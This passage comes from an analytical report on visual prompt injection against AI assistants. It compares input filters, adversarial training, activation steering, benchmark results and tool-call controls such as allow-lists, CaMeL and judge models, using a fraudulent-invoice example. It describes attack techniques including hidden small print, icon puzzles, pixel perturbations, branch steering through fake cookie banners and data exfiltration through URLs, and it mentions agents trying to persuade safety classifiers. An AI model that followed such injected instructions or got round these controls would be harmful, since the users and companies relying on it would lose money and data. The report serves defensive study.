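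| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

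Success rose steeply up to about 8 to 10 pixels and then levelled off, presumably because the models could read the words by then. On the 20-pixel images, heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0 to 0.7 per cent for Claude and from 74.5 to 26.7 per cent for Mistral. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for both models but left GPT-4o's unchanged.

To measure the distance between an image and its text, the team scaled both vectors to length 1 and took the straight-line distance between them:

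*d* = ‖ *v*/‖*v*‖ − *t*/‖*t*‖ ‖

Here *v* is the vector for the image and *t* is the vector for the text. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 with the embedding model JinaCLIP, and from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 with another, Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was shorter. Across the font sizes, the correlations were between −0.71 and −0.80 for JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Across the distortions, they ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. All of these were statistically significant except the weakest, which was for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

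These correlations are of limited use to a filter. Each compares ten or twelve averages, so it does not show how well distance identifies a single dangerous image. Above 10 pixels, the JinaCLIP distance kept shrinking but success rates barely changed, which suggests that the relationship comes largely from text too small to read. Distance also failed to rank different kinds of prompt by success rate. Prompts from an attack tool called GPTFuzz had the shortest average distance, 1.07, but never succeeded as images on GPT-4o. Those from another tool, TAP, averaged 1.12 and succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Distance seems to measure how legible text is, and most legible text is harmless.

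A working filter would also have no text to compare an image with. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured each image against the exact words they had printed in it, but a filter would need a library of known injections or a classifier trained on embeddings. Liu and colleagues' classifier of this kind caught about 3 per cent of attacks, with 0.3 per cent false alarms. In Du and colleagues' tests, the same kind of classifier caught 44 per cent, but with 25 per cent false alarms. In a blog post about the Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues recommend embedding distance only as a low-compute way to select images for closer inspection, alongside safety training.

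The study also measured compliance with harmful requests, not prompt injection as defined here. The message sent with each image told the model to follow the image's instructions, so a success didn't show that the image had overridden the user's task. The team had also turned off the guardrails on the three commercial models. An instruction to pay a different account isn't harmful on its face, so a model might treat it differently.

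The readability threshold carries over better, because a model cannot follow words it cannot read, but the threshold has probably dropped. In Vohra and Xu's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capitals half the time when they were about as tall as those in a 6-pixel font.

### What the filter would have to understand

Most of these methods look for instructions in a particular form, such as printed words or a QR code, but the model responds to an instruction's meaning, whatever its form. OCR finds no words in the icon puzzles that models solved in NVIDIA's tests, so a text classifier has nothing to examine. NVIDIA concludes that input filtering alone cannot keep up with such attacks.

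The objection applies to much more than icons. To be safe, a filter must recognise every image that could make the model act against the user's wishes, because an attacker needs to find only one that the model understands and the filter doesn't. Whenever the model learns to read smaller print or another language, or to solve a new kind of puzzle, the filter has to learn it too. Language alone is a practical problem, since in 24 per cent of Chen and colleagues' pages the injection shares no language with the page around it.

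Even a filter that read every image perfectly would also need to determine whether the employee asked the assistant to pay the invoice or only to file it. SnapGuard never receives the user's request, so it could not distinguish these cases. A filter that does receive the request has to determine what the assistant should do with the image, which is much of the assistant's own job.

How much this matters in practice depends on the attackers. NVIDIA did not show icons overriding a user's request, and a filter that stops printed instructions would still block the best-documented kind of attack. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a much weaker reason to go without one.

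### Using a vision-language model as the filter

Defenders of screening can reply that the filter should be a vision-language model too. It could then solve the rebus, read the small print and take the user's request into account.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether screenshots contained an injection. It caught 75 to 94 per cent of four kinds of visible attack and wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of clean images. Its advantage over text detectors was greatest for pop-ups, where it caught 75 per cent and the best text detector caught about 1 per cent from their wording. But GPT-4o caught at most 3 per cent of attacks that used imperceptible pixel changes, and a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, flagged nothing in any of the tests. The tests did not include icon puzzles.

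One drawback of screening is delay. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per image, and they cite research showing that users notice a worse experience when an agent takes more than 4 seconds to respond. SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it for OCR, but wrongly flagged 14 per cent of clean screenshots.

Smaller, specialised models can reduce the delay and cost of screening. Chen and colleagues trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters on pairs of screenshots that differed only in the injection, so that it could not rely on the topics or layouts attackers prefer. It caught about 93 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of clean pages. The best general-purpose model they tested on screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrongly flagged 28 per cent. They did not test the most capable models on screenshots. On text, those models cost 19 to 181 dollars per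 1,000 pages, compared with about 18 cents for the small detector.

A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent is still high when attacks are rare. Suppose that a company receives 100,000 invoices, 100 of which contain an injection, and that the detector performs as well on invoices as on web pages. It would catch 93 of the malicious invoices and stop about 6,000 clean ones. Someone would have to check every stopped invoice, and after approving dozens of harmless ones in a row, they might well approve a malicious one. False alarms become more common when the filter checks parts of a page separately. Liu and colleagues calculated that a rate of 2.5 per cent per passage becomes about 15 per cent per page when a page has six or seven passages.

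The filter also has to read the attacker's image, so an instruction that steers the assistant might also make the filter approve the image. A filter that has no tools and can answer only yes or no could not make a payment itself, but its mistake would let the image through. Known-answer detection uses this weakness as a test. The filter gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably overridden its instructions. The method caught none of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' text tests and 2 per cent of those in Du and colleagues'.

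If the filter and the assistant use the same model, an image that fools one may well fool the other. Different models are less likely to make the same mistake, but the assistant may then recognize something in the image that the filter misses.

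## The case for training models to ignore instructions in images

Supporters of training would make the assistant's own model better at inferring what the user wants, instead of building a filter to do it.

Their best argument is that the model has more information than the other controls. When the employee uploads the invoice, the model receives the developer's rules, the earlier conversation, the typed request and the picture in one sequence. A screening tool often receives only the picture, and a check on the payment call may receive only a payee, an account and an amount, so neither can reliably determine whether the employee wanted the invoice paid or only filed.

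Training could also help when the model understands an image that a filter doesn't, such as a row of icons. A model that has learned not to follow instructions in images can understand the icons without obeying them. In principle, the same training would work for small print, decoded QR codes and languages that no filter designer thought of. Altered pixels are a harder case, because they can push a model towards an output without containing anything the model could recognise as an instruction.

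Another advantage is that making one model more robust protects every product that runs on it, with no extra delay for each image. This matters because a great many products run on a few models, and some of their developers will never build a filter or will set permissions carelessly, as with the Zapier configuration that approved every call. But an attack that beats the model will work in every product that has no other defence.

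### Ranking the system prompt, the user and the tools

Role tags affect a model's behaviour only after it has been trained to use them. Developers train the model on conversations in which instructions from different roles conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranking one. Usually, the system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and text in tool results has no authority of its own. If the system prompt limits payments to listed suppliers and the employee asks to pay somebody else, the model should decline. If a web page fetched by a tool contains a request for payment, the model should treat the request as information about the page.

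Users sometimes want a model to follow the instructions in a document, so the training examples have to include cases where following them is correct. Otherwise the model will learn to disregard documents altogether.

Ranking instructions by role is not enough in the invoice case, because the uploaded picture has the same role tag as the employee's messages. The model also has to learn to treat words in a picture as part of the picture's content unless the user adopts them as instructions. Sansoterra and colleagues' results suggest that text examples alone would not fully teach this rule.

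### Training on planted instructions

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. To make an example, a developer takes an ordinary question about a picture, adds an instruction to the picture, and prepares one answer that does what the user asked and another that does what the attacker asked. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested a version that uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs. Its standard form minimises

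loss = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(*u* | *x*) / *π*₀(*u* | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*a* | *x*) / *π*₀(*a* | *x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the user's question with the altered picture, *u* is the answer the user wanted and *a* is the answer the attacker wanted. *π* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the user's answer gains probability relative to the attacker's.

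Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and then receives a score. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions look official or urgent.

Both methods can train a model to ignore too much. A model that ignored all writing in pictures would resist every printed injection, but it couldn't read an invoice. In Lu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from 25.1 to 2.3 per cent, but correct answers about clean images also fell, from 49.6 to 40.7 per cent. They suspect that the training weakened the model's ability to follow instructions in general. They also argue that such training works poorly against attacks unlike those in the training data, although in their tests it worked fairly well against a kind of planted instruction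 that the training data did not include.

### Steering the model's activations

Adversarial training permanently changes a model's weights. ARGUS, Lu and colleagues' own method, instead adjusts the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) while it produces an answer.

To find out which way to adjust them, the team took pictures with planted instructions and ran each through the model with the user's answer attached, then again with the attacker's answer attached. They recorded the activations at every layer and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart:

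P(following the attacker) = σ( *w* · *a* + *b* )

In this formula, *a* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns. The probes were almost always right in most layers. That accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the answers differed in content and a probe might have learned to recognise the kind of answer. The team got better evidence by shifting activations in the middle layers. The model followed the user more often when they shifted the activations against *w*, and the attacker more often when they shifted them along *w*.

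Pushing too hard made the answers worse, so after the first token, which always gets a fixed push, ARGUS calculates the smallest shift that will do:

*a*′ = *a* − *αw*, where *α* = max( 0, ( *w* · *a* + *b* + *τ* ) / ‖*w*‖² )

The margin *τ* sets how far onto the user's side the activations must end up. Suppose *w* has length 1, the margin is 2 and the score *w* · *a* + *b* is 3, which is on the attacker's side. Then *α* is 5 and the new score is −2. If the score is already −4, *α* is zero and ARGUS changes nothing. Several directions separated the two behaviours, so the team also searched for the mixture that best preserved correct answers.

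Another probe, in the early layers, switches the steering on only when it detects signs of an injection. A final probe, in the late layers, checks whether the finished answer still follows the planted instruction. If it does, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal. The table compares ARGUS with other defences on images.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Correct answers, injected image | Correct answers, clean image | Added time |
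|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | 0 |
| General warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Adversarial training | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 |
| Editing the instruction out of the image | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image made the problem worse, perhaps because the warning drew attention to them. Editing the image, a form of screening, gave the best protection and barely reduced accuracy, but took nearly 13 seconds.

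Much of ARGUS's score depends on its last probe. Without it, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time, a higher rate than with adversarial training. The probe is used to discard bad answers, which is closer to an output-level control than to making the model robust. The search for a better direction mattered less. Removing it reduced correct answers on injected images only from 46.3 to 44.5 per cent.

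The attacks were also easy to read. The team printed each planted instruction in black on a white block beside the picture. Each case had one user instruction and one planted instruction, and in the final test every planted instruction told the model to print random strings. These tests don't show how ARGUS would handle icons, faint text or a payment call. The image experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. Like the defence in *AVERT*, ARGUS needs access to a model's activations, so only Anthropic could add a similar defence to Claude, and only OpenAI could add one to GPT.

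### Anthropic's browser tests

The most detailed evidence from an AI lab comes from Anthropic's browser tests. In November 2025, when it made its Chrome extension more widely available, Anthropic reported results against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0 per cent of the attacks it encountered. The extension's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

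The older Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards had a rate of 2.0 per cent, a quarter of the rate for Opus 4.5 without them. Those safeguards were mainly classifiers that scan incoming content, and changes to how Claude responds when a classifier flags something. The November figures are therefore better evidence for screening content than for training models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a harder test. It used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments that had not appeared in training. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports a revised version with 110 environments and attacks first developed against the older Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

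| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

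The much-quoted result of zero successful attacks against Opus 5 was measured with auto mode, which combines probes that look for injected instructions in tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without auto mode, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 environments. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, but without it attackers succeeded in 71 environments. Anthropic did not report how much the probes and the classifier each contributed in these browser tests.

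Only the column without added safeguards bears on training, and it shows a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. General capability cannot fully explain the results, because Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet 5 and did far worse. Differences in training are the most likely cause, though Anthropic did not test the effect of its injection training separately. Even in this column, the September results did not come from a single model, because Fable 5.1 sends older models some of the requests that its cybersecurity and biology classifiers flag. Those models produced 21 of its 29 failures.

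A model that resists every attack in 129 environments may still fail in others. Even if those environments were a random sample of the pages people visit, zero successful attacks would be statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2.3 per cent of environments. The sample was not random, because Anthropic selected environments where the model was sure to encounter the attack.

### Screenshots, text and uploaded pictures

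The attacks in the browser tests reached the model through screenshots or page text, and Anthropic did not report the two separately. Its tests of graphical computer use, where the model operates a program through its visible interface, are probably closer to visual prompt injection. In these tests, Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported that two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

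Opus 5 followed 0.18 per cent of these attacks with extended thinking and 3.57 per cent without it. The July card had reported 0.39 per cent without thinking, but Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on by mistake in those runs. The corrected figures suggest that a robust model may become less robust when a developer turns off thinking to save time or money.

Test results are mixed on whether screens are harder to defend than text. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test, but single attempts in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. But under Shade, Opus 5 did better on graphical tasks than on coding, where 2.68 per cent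 of attempts succeeded. The coding and graphical tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

None of these figures directly covers the expense assistant. The July card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in tool results, including screenshots, but an invoice uploaded by the employee arrives in the user's own message. The results also don't give separate rates for printed text, symbols and altered pixels.

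### Comparing the laboratories

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark lets readers compare models from different companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on many models. They are meant to make a model take harmful actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money, during coding, tool use or graphical computer use.

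The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The probability that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. It was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic states that the Claude models had no additional safeguards, whereas the others ran on their public services and may have had some, which would, if anything, put Claude at a disadvantage in the comparison.

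By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and 4.1 per cent in graphical computer use. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 per cent. If robustness came automatically with progress in AI, the gap between companies would probably be smaller.

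Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. The September comparison predates Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it does not rank the current leaders.

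Companies also differ in what they disclose. In a comparison of safety documents from 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which came from testing known attacks on the connectors that link the model to outside services. It found no injection benchmark in Google's documents for Gemini 3.x. For Meta, it listed AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. These disclosures are too limited for a comparison as detailed as the one between Claude models.

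### New attacks on the same model

The developers do not treat low attack success rates as a guarantee. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk, and it warned in later system cards that a model can do well on known attacks and still fail on new ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

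Between July and September, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks. The older version had succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts against Opus 5, but the new one succeeded in 90.93 per cent, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Screening tool results with probes reduced the rate to 18.21 per cent, but the new version still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

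Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and could try each one 200 times. A supplier who sends an occasional invoice has far less access. Fable 5.1 resisted the stronger attacker in all 2,826 requests it answered directly. Every successful attack in its test came through the older model it passes flagged requests to.

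## The case for checking what the assistant is about to do

Screening and training both aim to keep an image from steering the model. Supporters of output-level controls expect some images to steer it anyway, and want to limit what the assistant can do when that happens. These controls check or limit the model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule, another model can judge the action, or the harness can ask the user.

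An instruction in an image can take more forms than anyone could list, from small print to altered pixels. But the expense assistant can harm the company only through the tools that its developer connected, and the developer can list all of those. The assistant can make a payment, write a file, send a message or open a web address, and each of these actions leaves the model as a tool call that the harness has to process.

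A check on the tool call also works without anyone knowing what caused the call, so it can catch mistakes that filters and training aimed at injections don't address. If the company has never paid a certain account, a payment to it should be reviewed whether the account number came from small print, pixel noise or a misread digit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes this point about Anthropic's own check on tool calls, which is meant to block a dangerous action whether an injection, an honest mistake or an overeager model led to it.

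The control can hold even when the model has failed completely. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. *APort Vault* (2026), a study of attacks on a payment agent, distinguishes between a model's refusal to request a bad transfer and a later check that blocks the transfer after the request. According to the study, nearly all published measurements concern the model.

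### How three companies reached this view

Because text filters miss its icon puzzles, NVIDIA recommends that developers evaluate a model's responses for safety, intent and consequences before those responses run code, open files or change a system. It also recommends combining output filters with monitoring, rate limits and rollback, and requiring explicit confirmation before some sensitive actions. Developers should, in its view, analyse what an output means instead of matching keywords, and keep adjusting the defences as red teams find new attacks. NVIDIA doesn't test any of these measures in its post, so its demonstrations are better evidence against input filters than for output controls. An output filter that has to judge intent could also make many of the same mistakes as an input filter.

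Trail of Bits drew a firmer rule from its image-scaling attack, which is that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. It considers secure system design of this kind a stronger defence than its own advice on upload limits and previews. The rule plainly covers the Gemini CLI attack, but it is less clear what the rule requires when the employee types "pay this", because the employee has started the payment and the invoice only supplies the account number. A developer who read the rule narrowly would let the call through, even though the damage comes from a false account number.

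According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), early attacks were often blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's example is an email about a company restructuring that presents the theft of an employee's details as a routine compliance step. The email worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular request. OpenAI argues that to catch such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

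OpenAI therefore compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will succeed by lying or making threats, so the employer doesn't rely on the worker's judgement alone. Its software caps each customer's refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI combines this comparison with an older method from security engineering, which looks for sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the expense assistant, the invoice is a source and the payment tool is a sink. The company needs invoices, but it can restrict the payment tool.

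The comparison is imperfect because an employer can absorb a few undeserved refunds, but a company that sends 480 pounds to a fraudster loses the whole payment and still owes the supplier. A cap limits the size of each loss, but the company needs another check to prevent the loss.

All three companies propose these controls alongside other layers. OpenAI reports that safety training makes ChatGPT refuse in most of the attacks the company knows of, and it uses further controls for the rest. Trail of Bits still wants previews and size limits, and NVIDIA objects to relying on input filtering alone. They disagree with the supporters of screening and training mainly about which layer a company should rely on when the others fail.

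### Limits and allow-lists on tool arguments

Suppose the employee uploads the invoice and types "pay this". The supplier's real account number ends in 4417, but the picture leads the model to enter one ending in 9062. The payee's name is correct and the amount is still 480 pounds. Only some controls would stop this payment.

The simplest control is a set of fixed rules about the values in a tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a program called SCOPEGATE that applies such rules in order. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list. It then compares arguments such as accounts, customers and web addresses with allow-lists, which the paper calls the check that agent frameworks are missing. An agent's permission to use the payment tool doesn't cover payments to every account.

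Next, SCOPEGATE checks the amount, accepting it only if it is an ordinary finite number within the permitted range. A rule that only rejected amounts over 500 pounds would let through "not a number", a special value in software for which every greater-than comparison is false. For actions that must not run twice, SCOPEGATE also requires a unique key from a trusted part of the system, which limits repeated payments if the assistant gets stuck in a loop. SCOPEGATE treats any error as a refusal.

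The altered payment passes the tool check and, with a ceiling of 500 pounds, the amount check. It fails the account check because 9062 is not on the company's list. If the company had set only the ceiling, the payment would have gone through.

### A plan made before the image is read

A developer can also limit which tool calls an agent can make. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In plan-then-execute, one of the paper's six patterns, the model chooses its tool calls based only on the user's request, and the harness then carries out that list regardless of what the untrusted content contains.

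In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the model set both before reading the calendar. The entry can still change the email's contents.

If the employee types "file this", the plan contains no payment, and nothing in the image can add one. If the employee types "pay this", the plan allows exactly one payment, and an instruction in the image to pay twice, delete a record or email the supplier list has no effect. But the plan leaves the account number blank and the model fills it in from the invoice, so the payment to 9062 still follows the plan.

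The pattern also works poorly when the necessary steps are written in the untrusted content itself, such as a to-do list in an email. *ToolFence* (2026) handles such cases by letting the set of permitted actions expand in a controlled way, instead of fixing it once or ignoring outside content entirely.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a record of where every value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it grew out of the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023.

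In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the content but has no tools. If the plan needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model extracts it, and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can use the label in later steps without processing the address itself. An instruction in the document therefore can't reach the model that chooses the actions. But it can make the quarantined model extract the wrong address, and the DeepMind team pointed out that the plan would then send the user's file to the attacker.

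CaMeL adds a check for this. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
details = quarantined_model("Find the payee, account and amount", invoice)
pay(details.payee, details.account, details.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags each value with capabilities, which record the value's sources and who may read it. When the program derives one value from another, the interpreter carries the capabilities over. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and either allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the system may send an email automatically only if the recipient's address is known and trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

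CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted, and an uploaded picture is normally part of the user's message. To use this design, the expense assistant's harness would have to send the typed words to the privileged model and the picture to the quarantined one. Otherwise the privileged model would receive the invoice directly.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the logic of such labels. In the simplest version, every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

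T ⊔ U = U

The decision to call a tool also gets a label. In an ordinary assistant, the model has already read the invoice when it decides to pay, so the decision is untrusted. With a quarantined reader, the decision comes from the employee's typed request and stays trusted, but the account and the amount are untrusted. A policy can set separate requirements for the decision and for each argument.

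Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a rule for exactly this kind of tool. They call a value tainted if it comes from an untrusted source:

always: send_money ⇒ not ( recipient tainted or amount tainted )

Under this rule, the interpreter refuses the payment to 9062 and also the payment to 4417, since both numbers came from the picture. A strict rule about origin would stop every payment whose details come only from an invoice, so in practice the harness would have to refer these payments to a person.

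Kolluri and colleagues let a user endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be risky for an invoice, because an employee who saw nothing wrong with the picture and endorsed it would make everything extracted from it trusted, including 9062. If the employee had to approve the payment itself, they would at least be shown the account number. For private data, Kolluri and colleagues kept approval for individual actions because so much depends on the situation.

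CaMeLoT also checks the program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and tests that map against rules about their order. One rule forbids isolating a computer until an earlier step has confirmed which computer it is. A company could write a similar rule requiring a supplier lookup before every payment, and a plan without the lookup would then be rejected before the assistant had done anything. This check can confirm that the plan includes the lookup, but the mismatch with 9062 would be found only when the program runs.

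### Screens and mouse clicks

All of this assumes a payment tool with named arguments. Some assistants instead operate a bank's website as a person would, by processing screenshots and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to that setting, which is difficult because the planner has to plan actions on a screen it never receives.

The planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee. At every step, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen, and a second quarantined call checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no answer to pick one of the branches already in the plan. To click a button, it gets only the button's coordinates from the quarantined model. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with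 about 5 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, where the tools have clear names and arguments.

An instruction on the screen can't add a step to such a plan, but it can affect which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks it because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie banners.

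CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can refer to the recipient of a payment, but a click is just two coordinates, and the same click could log in, delete a file or send money depending on what is on the screen. If the assistant typed 9062 into a bank's web form and clicked a button, the harness would receive some digits and a position. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes recovering some of the meaning with a check outside the agent's perception. Before the click runs, one classifier examines the part of the screen around the target and another examines the agent's stated reason. That could expose a fake button, but it would probably allow the click in the invoice case, where the button does make a payment and the employee did ask for one. A company that wants to control account numbers is better off giving the assistant a dedicated payment tool.

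### A judge that does not receive the image

A second model can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. If that model never receives the untrusted content, the content can't steer it directly.

Google uses this design in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a model called the User Alignment Critic, which receives information about each proposed action but no unfiltered web content. The critic approves or vetoes the action, and after a veto the planning model gets feedback and tries again. Parker names the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as inspirations.

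Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile content enters through them. It also removes Claude's explanations, since the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to approve an action. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the attempt without seeing the file, because nothing the user asked for justifies it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

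A developer who copied this design for the expense assistant would again have to remove the picture from the employee's message. The judge could then easily catch the model trying to pay when the employee typed "file this". If the employee typed "pay this", the judge would receive only a request to pay an invoice and a call that pays 480 pounds to the right supplier. Without the invoice, it can't distinguish 4417 from 9062, so it has to approve both or block both. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem that when the user hasn't named a value, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

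The employee could help by typing the account number, as long as the judge works from those typed words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes sessions in which a user gave a landlord's account number, asked about a notice that contained a different one, and later asked to pay the rent. By then, software had condensed the conversation into a summary. Rules generated from the user's own words never allowed payment to the account in the notice, but rules generated from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases because the summary listed both numbers side by side.

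An instruction that has steered the agent may lead it to make a call that the classifier allows. Anthropic therefore also keeps auto mode's probes on tool results, so an attacker has to get past both.

### Asking the user

Trail of Bits makes user confirmation its rule. According to Parker, the agent in Chrome tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, and either asks permission or leaves the last step to the user. It also asks before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, which includes banks.

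An employee who is asked "Pay this supplier 480 pounds?" will approve the payment to 9062, because the name and the amount are both correct. The harness should also display the account number, copied from the tool call and not from the model's description of what it is about to do. If a hidden instruction changed the number and the printed one still ends in 4417, an employee who compares the two will notice. If a fraudster printed 9062 on the invoice, the numbers will match and falsely reassure the employee. Either way, the check depends on the attention of a person who may have approved many harmless payments that week.

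### Links that carry data

Opening a web page can leak data because the address can carry information. A hidden instruction could lead the assistant to open an address on the attacker's site with the company's account balance added to the end. The attacker then reads the balance in the site's logs. The request may run in the background, for example to load an image, so the user may not notice.

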